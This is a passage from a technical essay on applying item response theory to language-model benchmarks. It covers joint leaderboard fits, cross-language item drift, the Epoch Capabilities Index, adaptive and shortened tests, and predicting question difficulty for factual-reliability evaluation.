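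### A joint fit of two leaderboards

A tester can also fit the answers from all the benchmarks together, with one ability per model and one set of parameters per question. The shared models or questions then link the benchmarks on one scale, so the tester doesn't need to calculate a separate shift.

Software will often produce a common scale even when two benchmarks share no questions or models. If it uses a single normal distribution for all abilities, it in effect treats the two benchmarks' groups of models as equally good on average. A tester who fits 50 weak models on one benchmark and 50 strong ones on another would get plausible but misleading estimates without any warning.

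Takayama and Shimizu ran a joint fit on MMLU answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM, which have both questions and models in common. Of the 6,544 model entries, 6,465 appeared only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 only on HELM, and 22 on both. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of MMLU's 57 subjects and gave each of the 22 shared models a single ability per subject.

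The overlap made it possible to compare the same model's estimated ability from both sources. With the question parameters fixed, the HELM answers tended to give higher abilities than the Open LLM Leaderboard answers.

Much of the shift seems to come from scoring. The Open LLM Leaderboard data record the probability that a model gives to the correct option, while HELM records whether the model's chosen answer is right. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 therefore scores 0.6 in the first and 1 in the second. When Takayama and Shimizu instead counted each model's most probable option as its answer, accuracy on the Open LLM Leaderboard came much closer to accuracy on HELM. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects. Differences in prompts may explain some of them, and two entries with the same name may be different versions of a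 model.

The shift matters most for the 57 models that appear only on HELM, such as versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The joint fit treats their answers as directly comparable with the probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so it probably overestimates their abilities relative to the 6,465 open models. Their estimates are also less precise. For models on both leaderboards, the typical standard error was 0.50 standard deviations of open-model ability using HELM answers alone, and 0.13 using the Open LLM Leaderboard alone.

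An analyst could subtract the average shift of the 22 shared models from the HELM results, but the correction would be rough because the shift varies so much. Takayama and Shimizu recommend aligning prompts, answer extraction and scoring before combining the data. This seems right, especially for factual benchmarks, whose rules differ more than those of two multiple-choice leaderboards.

### The same questions in another language

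Shared items can only link two tests if their difficulty doesn't change between them. This condition can easily fail when a benchmark is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 language models on 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and 103 models on 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted item response models separately for each language and, for MMLU, for each of six subject areas. They used Kendall's W to measure how similar the order of the questions was across languages.

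| Parameter | Mathematics | MMLU subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Floor (3PL) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (2PL) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| Expected from unrelated rankings | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The last row follows from the formula for W, which gives about one divided by the number of rankings when they are unrelated. Rankings of questions by difficulty therefore agree moderately across languages, but rankings by how well questions separate strong models from weak ones barely agree. In one MMLU subject area, agreement on the second kind of ranking is no better than chance.

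Discriminations from an English benchmark are a poor guide to those of a translated one. Dhar and colleagues found that the discriminations of mathematics problems had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain this, because when they split the panel in half and fitted each half separately in the same language, the average correlation was 0.61.

Dhar and colleagues also tested individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Here the groups are the same models working in two languages. A model may have lower overall ability in Swahili than in English, so the test has to allow for that gap. To align each language's scale with English, they used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages as anchors. They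 then checked whether the difficulty of each remaining question still differed.

On average, 48 percent of the remaining mathematics problems and 32 percent of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The share for MMLU ranged from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. Across all the tested questions, difficulty changed by an average of 1.14 logits for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem in English would have a 24 percent chance if translation made the problem 1.14 logits harder. Some of the average change is estimation error, since with a panel of about 100 models, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.2 logits.

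Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions transfer better than others, because their difficulty rankings were more similar across languages. But their test of individual questions suggests the opposite, since it flagged 45 percent of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the most of any subject area, compared with 24 percent in the humanities. The two results may differ because science questions vary more in difficulty, so a shift of one logit changes their order less. For linking, the size of the shift matters more than the order.

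The anchors can't reveal a change that affects every question equally. If all the Swahili translations were equally clumsy, the models would seem less able in Swahili. Similarly, if two English benchmarks use different prompts and one prompt makes every shared question half a logit harder, the tester will mistake the prompt's effect for a difference between the zero points of the two scales.

### Linking whole benchmarks

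Testers often have only each model's overall score on a benchmark, without its answers to individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link such scores by treating each benchmark as if it were one item. Their formula resembles the 2PL:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-α × (C - D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope.

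The slope depends partly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the imaginary models A and B from earlier would answer 57.5 and 42.5 percent correctly. The logits of these scores are 0.3 and -0.3, so a one-logit gap in ability becomes a gap of only 0.6 logits in score. In the formula, this mixed benchmark has a difficulty of 0.5 and a slope of 0.6. If all the questions had the same difficulty, the slope would be 1.

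Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link the benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained on average 71 percent of the variation between models. The estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think the fit exaggerates how difficult they are.

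The method is mainly useful for studying long-term trends, which individual benchmarks can't show because they saturate within months or years. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to make forecasts and showed that such data could reveal a sudden acceleration in progress.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from public leaderboards or the models' developers. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores to allow for guessing and for known errors in the answer key, which has roughly the same effect as a floor and a ceiling. When a model has several scores on one benchmark from runs with different settings,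 the index uses the highest.

A Bayesian fit then gives each model a range of plausible capabilities. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same ten-point gain on this scale can correspond to quite different gains in accuracy on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

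A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, because each update fits all the data together, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in *The Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart (2026). Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same version of the index.

Two indices can use the same formula and still not be comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

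### What a single score leaves out

A single capability number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good results on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

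Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent in an earlier round. They write that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work, partly because benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

Epoch AI's index includes two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified and TriviaQA (an older set of quiz questions), so each has an estimated difficulty on the common scale. But the other benchmarks are mostly about mathematics, coding, reasoning and computer use. A model's capability score is therefore weak evidence of whether it knows more facts than other models of similar strength. The score also doesn't measure how often the model guesses, so two models with equal scores could have very different hallucination rates.

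A separate index of factual reliability would be more useful. Epoch AI already calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, so this one would not need new statistical methods. Getting comparable results from enough factual benchmarks would be harder.

### What a common factuality scale would need

The first requirement is to apply the same search rule to every benchmark, because linking a test that allows search to one that doesn't would mix two different skills. The simplest rule for a scale of factual recall is to switch search off for every benchmark.

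The prompts and graders also need to match. The same models got different ability estimates on the two MMLU leaderboards, even though the questions were the same and each had a fixed set of options. Graders can disagree more on open factual questions, for example over whether a wrong guess counts as an error if the model expresses doubt. Benchmark makers would need one grading rule and preferably one automatic grader, and they should check the grading on a sample of answers that people have marked.

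Testers also need to handle abstentions the same way across benchmarks. For the knowledge scale, they can ask every model to answer the questions it skipped. Willingness to guess is harder to link across benchmarks because it depends so much on the instructions. Reporting it separately for a few standard instructions would be safer than putting it on a common scale.

Each benchmark should also include the same set of secret questions. Fifty may be enough. If 100 independent models calibrate each benchmark and about half of them get each shared question right, the standard error of the shift is 0.04 logits, or about one percentage point in a predicted error rate near 50 percent. With 30 models per benchmark, it is 0.07 logits. The shared questions should cover the benchmarks' main subjects and a range of difficulties, since questions about rivers would be a poor link between two tests of medicine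 and law.

Keeping the questions secret is difficult, because a tester has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. It would help if the developer agreed not to store them or train on them. The organisers could also replace some of the questions each year and use the rest to link the old set to the new one. If the difficulty of one shared question drops much more for new models than the difficulty of the others, that question may have leaked, and the organisers should stop using it to link the sets.

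Running the same models on both benchmarks would give a second estimate of the shift. If the tester ran thirty unrelated models, and the differences between each model's two abilities had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error from that variation would be about 0.09 logits. The two estimates should then agree to within about 0.2 logits. A larger disagreement would mean that some shared questions have changed in difficulty, or that the benchmarks measure different kinds of knowledge, in which case the tester should report two abilities for each model instead of one.

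## Shorter tests and tests that adapt to the model

If a well-chosen set of fifty questions can link two benchmarks, a small set might also replace most of a benchmark, which could save a lot of money and computing time. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of over $10,000 in fees, or 4,000 hours of GPU time, for testing one model on HELM. A tester can either give every model the same short test or let a program choose each question based on the model's earlier answers.

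### Which questions are most informative

A question's information is p(1 - p) in the Rasch model and a² × p(1 - p) in the 2PL. It is highest when difficulty equals ability, because that is when whether the answer will be correct is hardest to predict. It falls as the gap between difficulty and ability widens, and falls faster when discrimination is high.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information, discrimination 1 | Information, discrimination 2 |
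|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A question with a discrimination of 2 measures a model's ability more precisely than an ordinary question when its difficulty matches that ability, but less precisely when it is two logits too easy or too hard. To use such questions well, the tester needs a rough estimate of the model's ability, which is estimated during an adaptive test.

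A floor reduces the information, since a right answer may be a lucky guess. With the 3PL, the formula is

information = a² × (P - c)² × (1 - P) / ((1 - c)² × P)

When ability equals difficulty, a four-option question with a guessing floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1 provides information of 0.15, compared with 0.25 if the floor were zero.

### An adaptive test, step by step

Suppose a bank contains Rasch questions with difficulties a tenth of a logit apart. The program starts with a standard normal prior, so its first estimate of the model's ability is 0, with a standard error of 1. It gives the model the question whose difficulty is closest to that estimate, updates the estimate to the most probable ability given the prior and the answers so far, and repeats.

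| Step | Difficulty of question | Answer | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | right | 0.70 | 0.71 |

At step 4 the program has already used the question at 0.4, so it takes the next closest. In a 2PL bank it would choose the question with the most information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that this rule favours questions that both match the current estimate and discriminate sharply.

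The program stops when the standard error reaches a target. A target of 0.3 requires about 11.1 units of information. The prior supplies one unit, and each question adds at most 0.25, so the test needs at least 41 questions. If the tester instead drew questions at random, with difficulties spread evenly between -4 and 4, each would add about 0.12 on average for this model, and the test would need about 85 questions.

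Truong and colleagues found similar savings in a simulation of 200 test takers with abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution. They gave each test taker either random or adaptively chosen questions. To reach a reliability of 95 percent, the adaptive tests needed 53 percent fewer questions on average, and up to 86 percent fewer. Reliability here is one minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the ability estimates. The simulated test takers followed the Rasch model, so real savings could be smaller.

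The reliability reported for an adaptive test on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, looks too high. The test reached 95 percent reliability with 31 questions, but 31 Rasch questions provide at most 7.75 units of information, which limits reliability to about 89 percent when abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Reaching 95 percent would take about 76 questions. The simulated abilities may have been more spread out than the paper states.

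The size of the question bank also matters. The adaptive test on AIR-Bench drew on 5,236 questions. With a much smaller bank, it missed the target because it ran out of questions near each test taker's ability.

### Short tests with fixed questions

Maia Polo and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from about 100 questions. They fitted a multidimensional 2PL to answers from models on a public leaderboard and grouped questions with similar parameters. They kept the question closest to the centre of each group and weighted it by the group's share of the benchmark. They then combined the weighted score with the IRT model's predictions for the questions they hadn't asked.

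They collected results for 395 models and held back the newest quarter for testing. Using 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, the method estimated the held-back models' accuracy to within 1.9 percentage points on average. A simple random sample of 100 questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points for a model with 60 percent accuracy, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 380 questions. The method worked nearly as well on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance.

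*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used answers from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks, with 28,632 questions in total, to less than 3 percent of their original size. It first removed questions that were too easy, varied too little between models or didn't correlate with the overall score, then selected from the rest according to how much information each question gave about a model's ability. The short test reproduced scores on the individual benchmarks with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and the total score with an error of 0.58 points.

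Both projects show that large benchmarks contain many redundant questions, at least for models like those used to choose the questions. Maia Polo and colleagues' approach seems better suited to estimating hallucination rates, because each question they kept represents a known share of the benchmark.

### Adaptive tests of real language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested six language models at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. They calibrated six benchmarks with a 2PL on 102 other models. To check whether a short test measured something general, they used each score to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of similar skills. The table gives the average error in predicted rank.

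| Number of questions | Accuracy, random questions | Ability, random questions | Ability, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With few questions, replacing accuracy with ability helped most, and choosing the questions adaptively helped further. With 500 questions, the three methods differed little, but adaptive selection still made the scores much steadier from one point in training to the next, reducing a measure of their fluctuation from 10.2 to 4.9. Estimating ability from 500 random questions didn't reduce it.

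The adaptive tests also included fewer questions with wrong answer keys. A test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 such questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test, because mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination. But questions about common misconceptions can also have low discrimination, so an adaptive test may miss the shared errors that are most important for a factual benchmark to catch.

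Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks with a three-parameter logistic (3PL) model, using results from more than 3,000 language models for each benchmark. Their program picks each question at random from the five most informative ones, so that different models get different tests. Two models share only 11 to 23 percent of their questions on average, which should slow leaks. Each test has between 30 and 500 questions and stops when the standard error reaches a target.

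With a target of 0.1, the tests averaged 41 to 89 questions. The researchers compared results from these tests and from 100 random questions with ability and accuracy on the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Ability error, adaptive | Ability error, 100 random | Accuracy error, adaptive | Accuracy error, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
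| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 41 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 89 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The adaptive tests estimated ability at least as well as 100 random questions did on every benchmark, but they estimated accuracy slightly worse on two benchmarks and clearly worse on GSM8K. They were still efficient because they used fewer questions, but their advantage over random questions is much smaller for estimating an error rate than for estimating ability.

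The stated standard errors also seem too small. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, but the actual error was about twice that on three of the five benchmarks. One possible cause is that the program favours questions with high estimated discriminations, and these estimates are often too high. If the estimate is 2 and the true value is 1, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides only a quarter of the expected information, so a test made of such questions has twice the stated standard error. The tests of Li and colleagues depended heavily on discrimination, because reaching a standard error of 0.1 with 41 questions requires discriminations of about 3. With perfectly matched Rasch questions, it would take 400.

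### Saturated benchmarks and selected questions

An adaptive test can't select hard questions if its question bank has none. Zhou and colleagues fitted a 4PL to answers from 12 models on 11 benchmarks and concluded that this problem is common. Few of the 41,871 questions had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had abilities above 3. Average difficulty was lowest for ARC, at -1.2, and HellaSwag, at -1.0.

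The evidence of saturation is convincing for those two benchmarks, since their average ceilings were 0.95 and 0.93 and strong models get nearly everything right. The conclusion is less secure for Chinese SimpleQA, a set of 3,000 short factual questions. Its average difficulty was only 0.27, but its average ceiling was 0.71, so the fit implies that even a perfect model would miss about 29 percent of the questions. A more natural explanation is that many of the facts are obscure and none of the 12 models had learned them. Answers from so few models aren't enough to distinguish a very difficult question from one with a low ceiling. The difference matters for forecasts because better models will eventually answer a difficult question, but a low ceiling implies they never will.

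Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a selection of questions could rank models as people do. They took a reference ranking from two websites where people compare models' responses. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed; it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Questions | Including weak models | Strong models only |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
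| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with highest information | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 400 with highest information | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The rise in tau from 0.24 to 0.90 rests on few models. The values imply only seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. The selected 1,000 questions put 20 of these pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 13 for the full set. The same models supplied the answers used to select the questions, so the result may not hold for other models. People may also prefer a model for its style or helpfulness, so agreement with them is weak evidence about factual reliability.

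### When richer models choose worse questions

In their study of translated benchmarks, Dhar and colleagues tested selected questions on models that had not been used to select them. They fitted IRT models to 80 percent of the language models, ranked the questions by information at an ability of 0, and kept the top half. They then compared the remaining models' accuracy on that half with their accuracy on all the questions. The table gives the median rank correlation within each language.

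| Parameters used to choose questions | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Difficulty and discrimination (2PL) | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty and discrimination (3PL) | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and floor (3PL) | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| None (random questions) | about 0.96 | about 0.7 |

On MMLU, choosing questions with the full 3PL model worked no better than choosing them at random. Each MMLU test had only about 67 questions, calibrated on about 80 models, so many of the highest discrimination estimates were probably high by chance. When questions were chosen in one language and tested in another, selecting them simply by average accuracy worked as well as using the Rasch model.

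This is consistent with the 2PL's good results in adaptive tests. Hofmann and colleagues used priors to limit extreme discriminations and scored models by ability, which weights each question appropriately. Dhar and colleagues instead chose questions for a single level of ability and scored models by plain accuracy on them. Still, a tester with about a hundred models should first try selecting questions by difficulty alone, and add discrimination only if it improves the ranking of held-out models.

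### Rankings and error rates need different questions

Questions that don't help rank models can still greatly affect their error rates. If every model gets the same 400 questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, removing those questions leaves the ranking unchanged. But the error rate of a model that misses 180 of the others rises from 18 percent to 30 percent. The tester could correct for this by assuming that new models will also get the 400 right, but then wouldn't detect a model that gets some of them wrong.

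Li and colleagues removed questions that more than 95 percent of models got right and questions that correlated weakly with the total score. This cut HellaSwag from about 10,000 questions to 5,600. Removing easy questions is sensible for estimating ability, but people ask chatbots many easy factual questions and may least expect mistakes on those.

An adaptive test can miss a model's occasional mistakes on easy questions, because it mostly asks questions close to the model's ability. Suppose two models have an ability of 1, but one also gets wrong 5 percent of the questions it would otherwise get right. On 40 questions of difficulty 1, they would average 20 and 19 right answers, a difference far too small to detect. On questions of difficulty -3, their error rates would be 1.8 and 6.7 percent.

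Selecting questions by information doesn't help to measure low error rates on easy questions. If a model's true error rate on easy questions is 2 percent, estimating it with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 of them.

Very hard questions can make an adaptive test underestimate a new model that is better than the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question that no calibration model answered correctly gets the same maximum difficulty. Suppose that maximum is 4, but the true difficulties of these questions are spread evenly from 4 to 8. A new model with an ability of 6 would get half of them right, so an adaptive test that asked mostly these questions would estimate its ability at about 4. The tester would then predict an error rate of 27 percent on questions of difficulty 3, when the true rate is 5 percent.

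Li and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. They calibrated ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error was 0.13 for ability and 4.4 percentage points for accuracy, compared with 0.08 and 3.2 points when the models were split at random. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors if models improve rapidly or start to fail easy questions while answering hard ones, and they recommend updating the selected questions regularly.

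It therefore makes sense to rank models on factual reliability with adaptive tests and measure their error rates on a separate random sample. Testers can draw questions at random within bands of difficulty and reweight the results to match the mix of questions they care about. Random sampling keeps the estimated error rate for the benchmark unbiased even if the IRT model fits badly. The same sample can measure how often a model abstains, which an adaptive test would misjudge because it asks mostly questions near the limit of the model's knowledge. Short factual questions take relatively little compute and effort to run and grade, so there is less reason to limit their number than with long reasoning tasks.

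## Predicting the difficulty of questions no model has answered

A random sample of benchmark questions shows how often a model is wrong on that benchmark, but most questions people ask a chatbot aren't in any benchmark. To forecast the chance of an error on a new question, a tester needs to know its difficulty. Calibration estimates difficulty from the answers of a panel of models, but nobody can run a panel on every question a user might ask, and most users' questions have no answer key. The tester therefore has to estimate difficulty from the question's wording, facts about its subject, or someone's judgement.

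### Learning difficulty from the wording

Truong and colleagues predict difficulty from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Their embeddings come from Llama-3-8B and contain 4,096 numbers per question. A linear map turns them into a difficulty:

b = w0 + w1 × e1 + w2 × e2 + ... + w4096 × e4096

Here the e's are the numbers in the embedding and the w's are weights the program has to find. If an embedding had only two numbers, 0.4 and -1, and the weights were w0 = 0.5, w1 = 2 and w2 = -1, the difficulty would be 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.3.

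One way to find the weights is to calibrate the questions first and then fit a regression to their difficulties. Truong and colleagues instead put the map from text to difficulty inside the IRT likelihood, so the maximisation step adjusts the weights rather than each question's difficulty separately. Questions with many answers therefore count for more than questions with few. Once fitted, the map predicts a new question's difficulty from its text alone.

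Across the 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated question by question, and led to similar estimates of the models' abilities. Embeddings from a Mistral model worked equally well.

The researchers normally held out 20 percent of the answers, but to test predictions for new questions they held out whole questions. Only the held-out questions test whether the map generalizes, because a map with 4,096 weights can reproduce the difficulties of a few thousand questions almost exactly without learning a pattern that applies to new ones. The training data still included other questions from the same dataset, so the results show that a tester who has calibrated part of a dataset can predict the difficulty of the rest, which is easier than predicting the difficulty of a user's question.

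Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates, and the program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. The gap between the target and the map's prediction averaged 0.15 on test requests, but this doesn't measure how models did on the questions. In a separate check on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, eight new models' abilities estimated from the original questions had a correlation of 0.81 with those estimated from the generated ones. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. Someone would also need to check the answer keys for generated questions about obscure facts, since the model writing them may get the facts wrong.

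### From one kind of question to another

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested whether such predictions carry over to a different kind of question. They used the same collection of benchmark results and kept 11 scenarios, such as WikiFact and mathematics, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. Their model allows several abilities:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(α + u1 × q1 + u2 × q2 + ...)))

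Here α is a language model's baseline in that scenario, the u's are its abilities, and the q's are features of the question that a small neural network calculates from the embedding. This is multidimensional IRT, except that a new question's parameters come from its text.

The researchers trained on 80 percent of the questions in one scenario, then predicted answers to the other 20 percent and to questions from the other scenarios. They calculated a question-wise AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank the language models on one question, and an LLM-wise AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank the questions for one language model.

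In the Rasch model, the question-wise AUC depends only on the LLMs' abilities and the LLM-wise AUC only on the questions' difficulties, so a tester can rank the LLMs correctly even if the difficulty estimates are completely wrong.

Forecasting factual errors requires ranking questions by difficulty. Someone who uses a single model wants to know which of its answers to doubt, and a method that can rank only models would give a famous fact and an obscure one the same chance of error. Ranking questions isn't enough to estimate an error rate, because both AUCs would stay the same if every predicted difficulty were one logit too high.

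Shang and colleagues got strong results on both measures within a scenario. When they moved to another scenario, the ranking of models carried over fairly well in some cases, with WikiFact among the better scenarios to train on. The LLM-wise AUC was much closer to 0.5, so in many transfers the predictions were little help in identifying which questions a given model would miss.

The better transfer for ranking models is unsurprising, since models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Average accuracy in the first scenario might rank models in another scenario nearly as well. Shang and colleagues' method ranked models better than average accuracy did within scenarios, but they did not compare the two across scenarios.

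They also summarise each set of AUCs by its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of them exceed, which makes the results look better than they are. If the predictions were noise and half of 60 models answered each question correctly, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.075, and its 90th percentile over many questions would be about 0.60. If only 5 of the 60 answered correctly, it would be about 0.67. The failure to rank questions is also worse than it looks, because a 90th percentile near 0.5 means that about nine in ten language models have an AUC no better than chance.

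Shang and colleagues conclude that their method should supplement rather than replace direct testing on representative data. That seems right for forecasting errors in a new subject.

### What helps predictions transfer

Predictions tend to transfer better when the new questions resemble the old ones. Yao and colleagues left out each of their ten benchmarks in turn and predicted the answers to its questions. Prediction accuracy usually fell less for benchmarks whose embeddings pointed in a similar direction to the rest, such as LogiQA, a logic test, and more for unusual ones, such as GSM8K. But it fell a lot for MMLU, which was moderately similar to the others, so a tester can't rely on similarity alone.

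Ratings of what a question demands may predict its difficulty better than representations of its wording. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and also rated how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with a classifier that used simple word embeddings and with a fine-tuned language model that read the question. The table gives the average AUC for ranking questions.

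| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three did well on familiar tasks, but on new benchmarks the word embeddings were useless. The rated demands also gave the most accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their predicted success rates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Errors on individual benchmarks could be larger, because overestimates on one can cancel underestimates on another in the average.

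This is the most encouraging evidence that a tester can predict difficulty for a new benchmark, but it may not extend to rare facts. Questions about the length of the Nile and the length of an obscure tributary require similar reasoning and geographical knowledge. They differ in difficulty mostly because one length appears more often in the training data.

Another approach is to read the model's internal states as it processes the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on these states to predict whether an answer would be correct, then tested it on other question sets. For a small Llama model, the classifier kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma and Qwen models, it did worse on average than that guess. Gemma's largest drops were on PopQA, a set of questions about popular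 and obscure subjects.

### Explanatory item response theory

Instead of leaving a program to find useful patterns in an embedding, an analyst can choose features that ought to affect difficulty. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a survey of the field, calls models of this kind explanatory IRT. Gerhard Fischer introduced an early version, the linear logistic test model, in 1973. With an error term added, the formula is

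b = β0 + β1 × x1 + β2 × x2 + ... + e

where the x's are known features of a question, the β's are their effects, and e is the residual, the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. Suppose a fit to factual questions gave these effects:

| Feature | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.0 |
| Each tenfold increase in the subject's monthly page views | -0.8 |
| The answer is a date or number | +1.0 |
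| The fact is less than two years old | +0.7 |
| The question is in Swahili instead of English | +0.5 |

An English question asks when an old bridge opened, and the bridge's page gets 100 views a month. The question's predicted difficulty is 3.0 - 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.4, so a model with an ability of 2 has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly. If the same question were in Swahili, its predicted difficulty would be 2.9 and the model's chance would be 29 percent.

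If the residual has a standard deviation of 1, most English questions with these features have a true difficulty between 0.4 and 4.4. The language model's chance of answering one correctly could be anywhere from 83 to 8 percent. Fischer's original model had no residual, which amounts to assuming that all questions with the same features are equally hard. Any forecast for a single question should include the residual.

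Some features also depend on the language model. A fact from last year is new to a model trained two years ago but not to one trained last month, so the analyst should measure the time between the fact and the end of each model's training data. The effect of asking a question in Swahili should also vary between models, since some developers train on much more Swahili text than others.

The residual can be very large. Paquin and Jain fitted an explanatory model that regressed the difficulty of the 14,042 MMLU questions on nine features of each question's text, including its grammar, the rarity of its words and the share of names in it. They compared the result with other predictors. The figures come from questions they left out of each fit.

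| Predictors | Share of variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Nine features of the question | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Embedding of question and options | 12.7% |
| Subject label alone | 13.5% |
| Embedding and subject label | 16.0% |

The difficulties had a standard deviation of 2.24, and even the best prediction would reduce the uncertainty about a question's difficulty only to about 2.05. If a typical question has a discrimination of 1, a single answer from a model of average ability would reduce it to about 1.7. For a new set of questions with an answer key, running a few models is therefore much more informative than analysing the text. A tester can also do both, using the predicted difficulty as the centre of the prior.

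These figures are hard to reconcile with the good results of Truong and colleagues. Their embeddings are much larger, and the AUC and the share of variation measure different things, but neither fact fully explains the difference. Comparing both embeddings on the same held-out questions would help.

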